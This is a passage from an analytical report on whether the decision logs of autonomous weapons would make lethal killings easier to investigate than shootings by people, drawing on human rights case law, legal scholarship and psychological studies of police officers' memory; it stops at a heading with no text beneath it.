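# Whether machine records make autonomous killings easier to investigate than human shootings

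## What an investigation of a killing must establish

When a police officer or a soldier kills someone, the state has a legal duty to find out what happened, and the person who fired is often the main source on why. With an autonomous weapon there is no such person, because the weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a user has activated it. But the weapon can store its sensor data and its software's computations, so some writers argue that its killings would be easier to investigate than shootings by people.

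Suppose a man is shot dead at night beside the perimeter fence of a military camp. In one version, a sentry shot him while nobody else was near, and the sentry tells investigators that the man raised something that looked like a rifle. In another, there was no sentry, and a gun on a mast, with a camera and a heat sensor, detected the man, classified him as an armed intruder and fired. The investigators then have nobody to interview about the moment of firing, but they may have the gun's records. Whether those records are more useful than a sentry's account depends on what the law requires investigators to find out, which is much more than the sequence of events.

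### Weapons, recordings and logs

The campaign group Human Rights Watch explains in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) that a user activates an autonomous weapon, and software then identifies a target from data such as camera images, radar signatures or heat shapes and fires. No operator approves or reviews the shot, so the user has chosen to switch the weapon on but has not chosen the victim or the moment. With an armed drone, operators on the ground still decide whom to target and when to release force, as Christof Heyns, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, noted in a 2014 report that appears in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*. AI-assisted strikes fall between the two, with software proposing or preparing targets and a person approving them. After a drone strike or an AI-assisted strike, investigators can at least question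 somebody about the decision.

Two kinds of record matter here, sensor recordings and decision logs. A sensor recording is stored video, radar, sound or position data. It can exist whether a person or a machine decided to fire, since a police officer's body camera makes one just as the gun on the mast does. A decision log is a time-stamped record of what a machine detected, how it classified the detection, what thresholds applied and what it did. The nearest human counterpart is the shooter's account of what they saw, believed and intended. A weapon keeps a decision log only if its makers built it to, so some proposals would require logs by law.

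Opponents of autonomous weapons often want a human-decision requirement, a rule that a person must make each decision to use lethal force. *Defending the Boundary* (Brehm 2017), a legal study for the Geneva Academy, derives a similar rule from human rights law, that outside the conduct of hostilities people must be personally engaged in every use of force. For hostilities, Brehm asks for somewhat less, requiring active and constant human control over every attack, within limits of time and space. Brehm also wants people to stay involved enough in algorithmic targeting to explain the reasoning behind a particular decision. This demand concerns evidence as much as morality, and a weapon with a good enough log might seem to meet it without a person.

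### Where the duty to investigate comes from

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life but does not mention investigations. The duty to investigate dates from the European Court of Human Rights' 1995 judgment in *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom*. British soldiers had shot dead three members of the Provisional IRA in Gibraltar in 1988, believing the three were about to set off a car bomb by remote control. None of them was carrying a weapon or a detonator.

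According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of the Convention* (2025), a legal ban on arbitrary killing by state agents would be ineffective in practice without a procedure for reviewing whether their use of force was lawful. Article 2, together with the state's general duty to secure the Convention's rights, therefore implicitly requires an effective official investigation whenever state agents' use of force kills someone. The Court has since extended this duty to killings by private persons, suspicious disappearances and suicides, and, with some adaptation, to deaths from negligence.

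They have also explained why the state must investigate on its own initiative and cannot leave the matter to a family's lawsuit. When state agents kill someone, often only officials know the true circumstances, so a family that wants to sue or press for a prosecution needs an official inquiry to learn the facts. When only the authorities know what happened, the European Court of Human Rights can place the burden of explanation on the government, and it can draw strong inferences if the government withholds crucial documents. The same reasoning applies whether the knowledge is in a person's memory or on a disk. If only the army has the log of the gun on the mast, the dead man's family is no better placed than if only the army had access to the sentry.

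Outside Europe, the duty to investigate comes mainly from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the Covenant, set out this duty in its 2018 *General comment No. 36*. States must investigate when they know, or should have known, of a potentially unlawful killing, and also when potentially lethal force created a serious risk to life but nobody died. The Committee generally expects a criminal investigation, not just disciplinary measures, and refers states to the Minnesota Protocol for a more detailed standard.

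That standard is *The Minnesota Protocol on the Investigation of Potentially Unlawful Death (2016)* (2017), published by OHCHR, the UN human rights office. It revises a 1991 UN manual that grew out of work by a group of Minnesota lawyers. The Protocol is an expert document with no treaty force of its own, though international courts relied on the earlier version. Under it, the state must investigate every death it caused in peacetime, and every death it caused in wartime outside the conduct of hostilities, even if no one alleges that the killing was unlawful and the family has not filed a complaint.

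### What makes an investigation effective

In law, an "effective investigation" is one that is independent, prompt, adequate, and open to the family and the public. The European Court of Human Rights treats adequacy as a duty of means, so the inquiry need not end in a conviction, but it must be able to determine whether the force was justified and identify those responsible.

The standard is clearest from the failures the European Court of Human Rights has condemned. In *Ramsahai* (2007), Dutch police had fatally shot a man during an attempted arrest, and investigators did not test the officers' hands for gunshot residue, stage a reconstruction, examine the weapons and ammunition, or separate the officers before questioning them. In other cases investigators accepted the accused agents' account without hearing further witnesses. In *Benzer* (2013), which concerned the bombing of Turkish villages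 by military aircraft, the authorities did not investigate the flight log, a key to identifying who had carried out the bombing. Prosecutors also tried to keep the investigation documents from the victims' relatives. So even a record that bears directly on who did the killing does not help an inquiry if the people with access to it do not want the answer.

Investigators must therefore have no hierarchical or institutional tie to the people under investigation, and must also be independent of them in practice. The Court does not require perfect independence. It accepted an inquiry during a military operation abroad in which the investigators shared living quarters with the soldiers they were investigating. But it has treated excessive reliance on suspects' statements as itself a sign that independence was lacking. OHCHR adds that investigators must be able to compel witnesses, require the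 production of evidence and call on relevant experts. For the gun on the mast, those experts would presumably have to include someone who can read its software.

Delay, like bias, can defeat an inquiry. In one Northern Irish case the inquest opened eight years after security forces had killed the applicants' relatives, and the Court found a breach. Relatives must be able to take part as far as their legitimate interests require, but they cannot dictate every investigative step, and the authorities need not publish every police report. States may also withhold sensitive details of military operations, but OHCHR says that no state may restrict transparency so as to conceal a victim's fate or let those responsible escape. It is an open question how that limit would apply to classified targeting software, for example if investigators could read its log but relatives could not.

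### Killings in armed conflict

These requirements are looser for deaths that result from the conduct of hostilities. The law of war obliges states to repress grave breaches and suppress other violations but leaves the method to them, according to an article in the online forum Just Security. No rule lists the evidence that investigators must collect. A state that brings war crimes charges needs "sufficient" evidence, but it decides for itself what is sufficient.

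The Minnesota Protocol fills part of the gap with a graded scheme. If an attack appears to have caused casualties, the military should carry out a post-operation assessment, including of how accurate the targeting was. Reasonable grounds to suspect a war crime call for a full investigation, and a suspected lesser violation calls at least for further inquiry. If the fighting makes some step impossible, the Protocol says the state should record the reason and explain it publicly. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that the right to life continues to apply in war and that force consistent with the law of war is in general not arbitrary. It goes further than the Protocol on disclosure, saying that states should in general disclose their criteria for lethal attacks, the legal basis for specific attacks and how they identify military targets.

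States have not bound themselves to that scheme by treaty, and a large difference remains between peacetime and battle. If the man at the fence dies in peacetime, independent investigators must examine his death even if no one suspects wrongdoing. If he dies in a battle around the camp, the army that placed the gun may be the only body that ever examines the log, and it may check only that the weapon hit what it aimed at. Battle is also the setting in which most governments have discussed autonomous weapons.

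### Four questions and the evidence for them

To meet these standards, an investigator has to find out what happened, why this person was attacked, whether the force was lawful, and who is responsible. This report uses "investigability" to mean how far an independent investigator can answer those four questions. Evidence that settles one question may be useless for another.

*What happened* covers the cause, manner, place and time of death and the surrounding circumstances. Investigators usually establish these from autopsies, ballistics, the scene, witnesses and recordings, and OHCHR wants them to check each source against the others. Digital material has become steadily more important, and investigators must take special care to authenticate it, according to *Office of High Commissioner Launches Revised Guidelines for Investigating Unlawful Killings*, a commentary on the Protocol. Sensor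 recordings help most with this question, and they help equally whether a person or a machine fired.

To learn *why this person was attacked*, investigators look to the shooter's account, orders, intelligence reports, radio traffic and any earlier contact between killer and victim. The UN Human Rights Committee expressly requires states to establish "the reasons and legal basis for targeting certain individuals". Motive is part of this question. In *S.T. v. the Czech Republic*, a July 2026 judgment listed on the European Court of Human Rights' *Article 2* page, part of the complaint about a Roma man's death after police restraint was that nobody had properly investigated a possible racist motive. A decision log would show the label that the software gave the man at the fence and the threshold that he crossed, but it would not by itself show why the software gives that label to people like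 him.

*Whether the force was lawful* depends on the legal setting. In policing, officers may use potentially lethal force only when strictly necessary to protect life or prevent serious injury from an imminent threat. In hostilities, attackers must distinguish civilians from military targets, avoid civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and take precautions. Investigators therefore need to know what threat existed, what alternatives were available, how commanders planned the operation and, often, what the shooter believed.

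An investigation must establish *who is responsible*, which can include people other than the person who fired. OHCHR tells investigators to identify complicit officials in the chain of command, along with policies and systemic failures that contributed. Orders, authorisations, training files and test results are the usual evidence. A finding on lawfulness does not settle who is responsible. The European Court of Human Rights lists an October 2026 decision, *M.Ö. v. the Netherlands*, about two police officers who fired at the applicant. A domestic court recognised the shooting as illegal, but the officers were not prosecuted.

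### Belief, intent and a machine that has neither

A killing can be lawful under Article 2 even if the shooter was wrong about the facts, as long as the force rested on an honest belief that the shooter held for good reasons at the time. The European Court of Human Rights asks whether the belief was honest and genuine. It uses reasonableness as a test of honesty, because judges are unlikely to accept a belief as sincere if the person had no subjectively good reasons for it. The court confirmed this position in 2016 in the case of Jean Charles de Menezes, whom London police had mistaken for a suicide bomber. National laws differ over whether an honest belief is enough or whether it must also be reasonable by an outsider's standard. Under either rule, two shootings that look identical on video can differ in law because the shooters believed different things.

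Intent matters similarly in war crimes. Intentionally directing an attack against civilians is a crime, but civilian deaths in an attack on a military target may be lawful. The Just Security article argues that, to tell a breach from an accident, investigators have to establish what the users of a weapon knew, or had reason to know, about its likely effects.

*McCann* shows that a state can be responsible for a killing even when the soldiers who fired honestly believed they had to. The judges accepted that the soldiers believed this, and did not find a breach in their actions alone. By ten votes to nine, the court still held that the United Kingdom had violated Article 2, because those who planned and controlled the operation had let the suspects enter Gibraltar and had made too little allowance for the chance that their intelligence was wrong. The facts came mainly from the transcript of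 the Gibraltar inquest, where the soldiers gave evidence.

With an autonomous weapon, investigators have only that second line of inquiry. Its software produces a label and perhaps a score, which it compares with a threshold. The software has no beliefs, honest or dishonest, so a log of a misclassification records an error without showing whether the law excuses anyone for it. Investigators have to ask the people who designed, authorised and launched the weapon whether they knew how often it mistook a farm tool for a rifle, who chose the threshold, and who decided to switch it on beside a path that villagers use at night.

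Human Rights Watch doubts that this line of inquiry will lead to individuals being held liable. It expects obstacles to convicting operators for the unpredictable acts of machines they cannot understand, and to holding programmers and developers liable in civil law. It concludes that such weapons would create an accountability gap. The Just Security article supports part of this argument. A user may not know when, where or against whom the weapon will fire, and many engineers and commanders may have made the relevant choices, some of them long before the attack.

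The argument is strongest for errors that nobody could have foreseen. It is much weaker where the makers had measured the error and the commander had read the figure, because someone can then be called to account for what they knew. It also does not cover the state, whose responsibility under the Convention does not depend on any individual's criminal guilt. But in each case most of the proof is in test reports, design decisions, procurement files and launch orders held by ministries and manufacturers, and the weapon's decision log from the night of the killing will contain little of it.

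## The argument that machines leave better evidence than human shooters

Even if a decision log contains little about who approved a weapon or launched it, it could contain a good deal about the seconds before the weapon fired. In a human shooting, those are the seconds for which investigators depend most on the shooter. Several writers have therefore suggested that autonomous weapons would leave investigators better off. Written as a chain of steps, the argument runs like this:

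1. When a person kills, investigators rely on the shooter's account of the decision, which may be false, mistaken, pieced together later or missing.
2. An autonomous weapon can record what it sensed and what its software computed, up to the moment of firing.
3. It is harder to bend such a record than to bend a story.
4. So an independent investigator can establish more about a killing by an autonomous weapon than about a similar killing by a person.

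### What each step needs

Shooters who may go to prison have a reason to lie, and their colleagues may have reasons to help them. Heller's *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* gives the example of an executed prisoner of war whose killer may stay unidentified because nobody in the unit will name him. Many legal systems also allow suspects to remain silent.

Honest shooters can mislead an inquiry too. Trabucco and Heller's *Beyond the Ban* describes experiments in which people who had the chance to use a gun were more likely to classify objects in other people's hands as guns. Suppose that the man at the camp fence was carrying a rake and the sentry saw it as a rifle. Even skilled questioning will not reveal the rake, because the sentry never saw one, and experiments on memory suggest that the sentry's account will pick up further errors afterwards. Still, investigators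 of shootings also have wounds, bullets, radio traffic and often video. The argument's first step therefore matters most where the shooter's account is nearly the only evidence, as with a lone sentry at night.

The important word in the second step is "can". If its makers chose, the gun on the mast could store the camera frames and heat images, the man's path along the fence, the label "armed intruder", the score of 0.83 against a threshold of 0.80, and the time of the command to fire. Investigators could then replay the decision by running the same software on the stored inputs to see whether it reached the same result. They could also run a counterfactual test, changing one input, for example by removing the rake from the man's hands, to see whether the gun still fired. They can ask the sentry whether he would have fired at an empty-handed man, but his answer would be a guess about himself.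 Rerunning the decision is the most distinctive thing a machine offers an investigator, and a camera alone does not make it possible.

The third step is true of the gun's software, which has no job or friends to protect, but not of the officers who keep its files. They have both, and they can delete a log, overwrite it or hand over only part of it. An army could lodge a digital fingerprint of each log with an outside body. This is a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file, so it would expose editing, but it would not bring back a deleted log unless the outside body also held a copy. An enemy could also feed the gun false signals, which the log would then accurately record.

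The conclusion compares machines with people, so it also depends on how well human shootings are recorded. Heller quotes *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. The study counts digital trails and logs among the features that could help an investigation, but adds that these advantages may not be unique to autonomous weapons. A camera on the sentry's helmet would supply some of the same evidence.

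### Who has made the argument, and how strongly

Writers who defend autonomous weapons mostly argue that the weapons would break the law of war less often than soldiers do. They tend to mention evidence as a side benefit, or as a condition that they or others would attach to using the weapons.

*International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots* (Marchant, Allenby and colleagues, 2011) lists six reasons why robots might one day follow the law of war better than soldiers. The list comes from earlier work by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, one of the paper's eleven authors. Five of the reasons concern the robot's own performance. For example, it does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. The sixth is that a robot in a mixed team could objectively monitor everyone's conduct on the battlefield and report violations, and that its presence alone might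 make soldiers behave better. Trabucco and Heller summarise Arkin's idea as machines serving as "objective and incorruptible" reporters of what soldiers do. This argument concerns evidence about killings by people, which a robot could collect without a weapon or permission to choose targets.

In the UN *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) observed that makers can have robots keep a digital record of what they do, which might let others examine a robot's actions more closely than they can usually examine a soldier's. In paragraph 81, he suggested that because technology may allow closer monitoring and reconstruction of lethal operations, states could permit such weapons only if they carry recording devices and someone reviews all the footage after every lethal use, "regardless of the status of the individual killed".

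That last phrase would make the rule quite demanding. The review would cover even the deaths of enemy fighters in battle, which armies have little reason to examine individually. It would also remove the familiar problem that nobody looks at the recording unless someone has already complained. But the paragraph does not specify who would carry out the review, and an army checking its own footage would fall short of an independent inquiry. The paragraph also mentions only footage, which is a sensor recording, and does not require a decision log, so the rule would leave the software's reasons for firing unrecorded.

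Heyns suggested the recording rule in a report where he asks states to adopt national moratoria on the weapons, so he was not arguing in favour of them. The rule appears in paragraph 81 with several other ideas, including assigning responsibility in advance and splitting it among several people. Heyns credits Marchant and colleagues for the recording idea, but in their published article they propose robots that report on others, not compulsory review of footage.

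Sassòli (2014), in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, is more hopeful about the weapons. Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law in Geneva, had seen many violations by people in real conflicts. He thought it more reasonable to expect lawful conduct from someone who designs a weapon in a peaceful workplace than from a soldier under fire. His argument is about compliance, but it also has a consequence for evidence. If the important choices move from the battlefield to an office, they are made where people write things down. Sassòli's hope depends on the machine being able to perceive the information that the law makes relevant, apply the law to it, and avoid doing things its creators did not want. He also says that the accountability of the people who produce and program the weapons still needs clarifying.

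Akkus's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous Weapon Systems Under International Law* (2020), states the claim most strongly, listing among the benefits of such weapons a digital footprint that can "effectively track events and bring criminals to justice". But Akkus also finds a gap in responsibility that could harm victims' right to a remedy, and concludes that a human must be responsible for selecting the target and deciding to attack. Akkus can accept the claim about evidence in full and still support something close to a human-decision requirement, because a record can help an inquiry without outweighing the other reasons for keeping a person in charge.

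Heller makes the fullest case against the critics, arguing that they compare autonomous weapons with an idealised human who perceives accurately, reasons well, controls fear and anger, and reliably turns thought into action. Psychological research gives little support to this picture of soldiers in combat. Heller uses this mainly to argue about whether humans or machines would shoot more lawfully, but it also applies to evidence. Someone who objects that a machine cannot explain itself may be assuming that a soldier can, and will do so truthfully.

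Heller says less about evidence itself. He finds it hard to imagine that someone could deliberately use an autonomous weapon to commit a war crime without leaving some trace of the order or the programming in the machine. That is plausible, though deliberate crimes are probably not the most common kind of wrongful killing by such weapons. Heller concedes that the weapon's partly unpredictable behaviour would make it harder to prove that someone knew of a risk or disregarded it. He also notes that with a rifle it is usually fairly clear which soldier pulled the trigger. Investigators of a human shooting therefore normally begin with a better idea of who fired.

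### The parallel with discrimination by algorithms

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues (2018) make a more developed version of the argument in a different field. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, they ask whether algorithms make discrimination easier or harder to prove. A woman turned down for a job may suspect that her sex was the reason, but the manager can give another reason and may even believe it, which leaves courts with indirect evidence.

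Kleinberg and colleagues argue that an algorithm can be more transparent than a manager for the purpose of proving discrimination, even though its mathematics may be too complicated for anyone to follow. Investigators can look at the choices of the people who built it: which outcome it should predict, which facts about applicants it should use, and which past cases it should learn from. They can also feed it the same application with one detail changed. Kleinberg and colleagues add that this transparency requires rules that make organisations keep the data and the models and let outsiders examine them.

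Part of this applies directly to weapons. Suppose villagers suspect that the gun on the mast treats men in traditional dress as more threatening than men in jeans. Investigators with the software could replay thousands of scenes with the clothing changed and measure the difference. They could not do that with a human sentry, and would have to infer any prejudice from a few remarks and a single shooting.

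Other parts of the argument about discrimination apply poorly to killings. Discrimination depends on a comparison between how people are treated, and a counterfactual test makes that comparison. The law on killing mostly depends on other questions. In policing, an investigator needs to know whether the man was about to kill or seriously injure someone, and whether anyone could have stopped him by other means. A test might show that the gun would not have fired if his hands had been empty, but that would explain the shot without justifying it. Victims may also find it harder to get records. A rejected job applicant can often sue the employer in a court that can order it to produce them. Heyns points out that people harmed by an autonomous weapon would often have to sue from another country and would lack the money to do it.

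### Whether machines should have to explain more than people do

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and colleagues, 2019) argues that critics may be applying a double standard when they complain that nobody can explain why a machine learning system reached a particular result. People are not very transparent either, and they often misdescribe the causes of their own decisions. When people justify an action, they cite beliefs and aims. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called explaining behaviour in this way the "intentional stance". Nobody asks a judge to describe the brain activity behind a ruling, so the paper argues that an explanation in terms of reasons should generally be enough for an algorithm too, without an account of its inner workings.

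In the camp fence case, this would mean that investigators who accept "I thought he had a rifle" as the sentry's explanation should accept the equivalent explanation for the gun, that it classified the object as a rifle and the score passed the threshold.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*, defend the double standard, arguing that in some kinds of situation algorithms should be more transparent than people. They apply this to automated transport. Whether or not they are right about transport, I would need little persuading about weapons, for two reasons.

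Investigators can interpret a person's account because they see the world in much the same way. They know roughly how darkness and fear can make a long, thin object look like a rifle, and they can judge whether a sentry's mistake was reasonable. A classifier can make mistakes that no person would. It might label an object a rifle because of a fence post's shadow, and nobody could tell that from the label and the confidence score.

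An error in an autonomous gun's software also exists in every other gun that runs it, whereas a sentry's misjudgement is largely that sentry's own. Until someone finds the cause, each of those guns may repeat the killing. An inquiry that also has to prevent further deaths therefore has reason to ask for more than a record that the software classified the victim as armed.

Zerilli and colleagues give a good answer to the claim that killings by machines are impossible to investigate because neural networks are opaque, but their argument does not show that such killings are easier to investigate than human shootings. If people and machines both give poor explanations, the comparison depends on what other evidence each kind of killing leaves.

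### Objections and replies

One objection is that a log records how a machine classified something but not why. Marchant and colleagues retell a scenario about a robot sentry in a bar. A bartender points a finger like a gun to scare away a customer's hiccups, and the robot shoots the bartender. Its log might accurately record a threatening gesture, a high score and a shot. To learn why the robot mistook a joke for a threat, investigators would have to study its training data and its tests.

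Defenders can reply that replays and counterfactual tests reveal more than the label does, and that a human shooter often cannot give the real reason either. This reply depends on the quality of those tests. It also assumes that investigators have the exact software the weapon was running when it fired, since a replay on a later version shows only what that version does. Marchant and colleagues add that teams write programs with millions of lines of code, that no team member knows the whole program, and that some robots learn from experience. If a weapon's software changes in the field, its makers would have to store every version.

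Another worry is that too many people share the decision. Heyns lists programmers, manufacturers, sellers, commanders, the subordinates who deploy the weapon and political leaders, and doubts that any single person will understand how all the components interact. Critics expect each of these people to blame the others.

Heller replies that having many people involved might make it easier to hold somebody responsible, because it is enough if one of them knew. In his example, an autonomous weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it did not know it could make this mistake, but the programmer who tested its object recognition did, and could be convicted of aiding and abetting. Commanders could also be held responsible. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the *Orić* case that prosecutors can convict a superior without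 identifying the individual perpetrators, if they show that the perpetrators belonged to a unit under that superior's control.

This is a fair answer in law, but it helps the argument about evidence less, because the proof of what the programmer knew lies outside the weapon's log, perhaps with a private company in another country. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2022) says that it must be possible to establish legal responsibility when an autonomous weapon malfunctions. It would do so by examining whether human control over the weapon was adequate, which is also a question about people and procedures.

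Heller also argues that when a weapon makes a mistake nobody foresaw, no one is criminally responsible, but that the same is true when a soldier honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank. He is right about the outcome in criminal law, but the inquiries differ. Investigators can question the soldier about whether the mistake was honest, while with the weapon they can only ask whether anyone should have expected the mistake.

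Another objection is that the state holds the record and may leave it unexamined, as the Turkish authorities did with the flight log in *Benzer*. Defenders can answer that the state also has power over the sentry, whom it can coach, post abroad or order to keep quiet. They can add that judges may hold a missing document against a government, and that a missing log is easier to notice than a gap in a witness's memory.

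But a sentry who lied can later tell the truth. Soldiers leave the army, fall out with their officers, confess to a priest or talk to a journalist years later. A log reaches a journalist only if someone with access hands it over, and fewer people may know what happened when no person fired the shot. Any comparison with machine records should therefore consider shooters' confessions as well as their lies.

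Secrecy makes access even harder, and the state may have genuine reasons for it. A detailed decision log shows what the gun can detect and what score makes it fire. An enemy who learned this could slip past the gun, or dress civilians in a way that draws its fire. A sentry's statement reveals much less. Heyns notes that states' legal reviews of new weapons are internal and depend on good faith, and that states have no duty to disclose the results. Manufacturers may also withhold information as commercially secret.

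The usual answer is that secrecy need only limit publication. Investigators with security clearance could examine the log, and a court could hear evidence about it in private. The inquiry could then still find the facts. This would help the dead man's family less, because they could not see the log and would have to trust experts they had not chosen.

### Five conditions for a useful record

These objections don't show that machine records are worthless, but they show that a weapon's ability to keep a log isn't enough to make a killing easier to investigate. A record helps an investigation only if it meets five conditions.

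1. Someone makes the record. Autonomy does not guarantee this. Marchant and colleagues point out that by some definitions even an anti-personnel mine counts as a robot, because it senses its surroundings and acts on them, and a mine keeps no log at all. The record also needs the raw sensor data, because investigators cannot replay a label.

2. The record survives. A drone that explodes on its target destroys its own memory, so the log exists afterwards only if the drone transmitted it first. Yet one reason Heyns gives for states wanting autonomous weapons is that they can carry on when communication links are broken. The weapons with the best military case for autonomy may therefore be the least able to send their logs home.

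3. An independent investigator gets it. This means the complete log, from a body that cannot pick out the helpful parts, together with the version of the software that fired.

4. The investigator can read it. An unfamiliar file format, or software that runs only on the manufacturer's equipment, can leave an inquiry dependent on the company whose product it is examining.

5. It answers a question that the law asks. Investigators might have the gun's full log, intact and legible, and know to the millisecond when it classified the man at the fence and when it fired. They would still have to find out whether he was a danger to anyone, whether a warning would have been enough, and what the officer who switched the gun on had been told about its mistakes.

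## Experiments on shooters' memory and on people who watch footage

The case for machine records starts from the claim that shooters give poor accounts of what they did. Psychologists have tested part of that claim by staging armed encounters and checking officers' accounts against what happened. They have also tested people who watch recordings of police violence and found them unreliable too.

### What officers remember of a staged shooting

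In the experiment closest to the sentry's situation, Hope, Blocksidge and colleagues (*Memory and the Operational Witness*, 2015) put 76 Canadian police officers through a four-minute hostage scene in pairs. One officer in each pair carried a training pistol loaded with blanks and was told to respond as they would on duty, while the other stood alongside and watched. An actor held a knife to a hostage's neck, let the hostage go, threw the knife down and left the room. Both officers then saw him on a video feed, tucking a gun into the waistband of his jeans. He came back in, goaded the officers to shoot him and turned quickly towards them, throwing out his hands. The gun stayed in his waistband, but 33 of the 39 armed officers fired.

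The officers then sat in silence for about 45 minutes before writing down everything they could remember. The armed officers gave fewer correct details of the confrontation than the watchers, 38.7 on average against 45.8. But they did not make significantly more mistakes, and about 96% of what they wrote down was correct. Their heart rates had also peaked higher, at 126 beats a minute against 110 for the watchers, and the researchers' analysis linked the poorer recall to this extra stress.

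Accuracy was much lower under detailed questioning. The researchers asked 94 specific questions, modelled on the ones investigators ask officers after real shootings, and the two groups together answered only 57% correctly. On the questions about the man's gun, which would matter most to an inquiry, the armed officers, who had fired, were right 55% of the time, compared with 71% for the watchers.

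In their free accounts, 18% of the officers also wrote that the man had pointed a gun at them. They knew he was armed and he turned on them suddenly, so they may have seen what they expected to see. Or they may have inferred from having fired that he must have been aiming at them. Hope and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. The watchers, who had shot nobody and had nothing to justify, made the mistake about as often as the armed officers, which counts a little against the second explanation. But a watcher who saw a colleague fire could have made the same inference. Officers were surprised when the researchers told them that no gun had been pointing at them.

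The way investigators ask for an account seems to make little difference to how much officers recall overall. *A comparison of recall methods for high-stress critical incidents in police training* (Roscoe, Gough and colleagues, 2024) tested 42 Australian officers, who entered a room where two actors either went for guns or handed over envelopes. Interviews and written statements produced similar overall memory scores, although interviews brought out more about the surroundings. The researchers had calculated that they needed 52 officers, so they could have missed a modest difference.

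### What officers report after real shootings

Officers in a staged encounter know that nobody will die. Surveys cover real shootings, but researchers usually have no independent record to check the answers against.

*Perceptual and Memory Distortion During Officer-Involved Shootings*, by the psychologist Alexis Artwohl (2002), reports a survey of 157 officers who had been in shootings between 1994 and 1999. Of these officers, 84% said that sounds had seemed quieter, 79% had tunnel vision and 62% saw events in slow motion. About half could not remember part of the event, and 46% had forgotten some of their own behaviour. About a fifth (21%) had seen, heard or experienced something that they later learned had not happened or had happened very differently. One officer saw a partner go down in a spray of blood, ran over to help and found the partner unharmed, because the suspect had never fired.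 Another told colleagues that a suspect had been shooting from about 40 feet away down a dark hallway. There was no hallway, and the suspect had been about five feet away.

Klinger and Brunson (2009), in *Police Officers' Perceptual Distortions During Lethal Force Situations*, interviewed 80 officers about 113 incidents in which they had shot people. The officers reported muffled sound (82%), slow motion (56%) and tunnel vision (51%). Artwohl (2003) presents case histories of officers who did not remember firing.

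These percentages are not error rates, because an officer who heard a gunshot as a distant pop and says so has misled nobody. Artwohl asked about two-thirds of her officers to wait until after a group debriefing to fill in the survey, because she had noticed that officers often do not realise what they have got wrong until they see evidence against it. The delay made sense for catching errors, but by then the officers had heard their colleagues' versions. An earlier survey of 348 officers, given out within five days of the shooting, found memory loss in 22%, less than half of Artwohl's figure. The surveys show that distorted perception is common in shootings, but they do not show how many officers' first statements contain an important false detail.

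### Honest mistakes and lies

The experiments can suggest how often honest officers are wrong, but none of them measures lying. Hope and colleagues assured their officers that nobody was assessing their individual performance, so the officers had little reason to deceive anyone, whereas an officer who may face prosecution has a strong reason to.

Artwohl advises investigators to accuse someone of lying only if they have additional evidence of deliberate deceit. This is fair to honest officers, but it also gives dishonest ones an excuse, because if an honest person could easily have imagined a gun, proof that there was no gun doesn't show that the officer lied. *You don't need a rocket scientist to figure out what could happen*, a study of testimony in American trials over police killings, argues that expert witnesses on the use of force give police reasoning "a veneer of science" and help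 to shield officers from accountability, though not always successfully.

Some researchers who study officers' memory also have ties to the police. Hope's co-authors include a member of London's Metropolitan Police and William Lewinski of Force Science, a company that trains police officers. Their results don't flatter the police, so there is no obvious reason to distrust the findings, but lawyers defending an officer will find them useful.

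A sensor recording can only partly settle the matter. If the sentry at the camp fence had worn a camera, the video might show that the man never raised anything. It would not show whether the sentry mistook the rake for a rifle or lied about seeing one.

### Why people misexplain their own choices

Even an honest sentry with a perfect memory of the scene might not know why he fired. In their classic paper *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, as an outside observer would, and mistake the result for a memory of their own thinking. In one of their experiments, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row, which were in fact identical. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody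 mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked directly whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said no.

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some rounds, an experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had *not* chosen, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time they explained a choice they had never made, sometimes pointing to features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers found these explanations just as specific, confident and emotional as explanations of real choices. Johansson and Hall called the effect choice blindness. It is a problem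 for investigators who treat a detailed and confident explanation as a sign that it is true.

It is less clear how far either result applies to a split-second shooting. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people can report what they saw, thought or intended. They doubted people's reports of causes, but accepted that people name the right cause when it is obvious and plausible. "I thought he had a rifle" reports a belief, and that belief is the main issue in the law on mistaken killings. If the man at the fence had aimed a rifle at the sentry, the sentry would also be right about why he fired.

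It is hard to establish why the sentry mistook the rake for a rifle. Possible causes include the darkness, a radio warning an hour earlier and the man's clothes. The sentry will probably say it was the way the man held the rake, whether or not that made the difference, because that is a plausible reason for a sentry to shoot. If investigators ask whether the man's ethnicity played a part, a sincere "no" is weak evidence. In Artwohl's survey, 74% of officers said that they had responded automatically, with little or no conscious thought, so they may have come up with many of their reasons only when asked.

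Choice blindness probably carries over less well. People may hold a trivial preference for one stranger's face over another only loosely, but an officer will not forget which person he shot, and nobody swaps the victim afterwards. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), also defended people's reports about their own thinking, arguing that they are most reliable when people report soon afterwards on something they were paying attention to. That is a reason to take the sentry's statement early, although a sentry who fires in under a second has little time to attend to his own reasoning.

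### Whether officers should watch the video first

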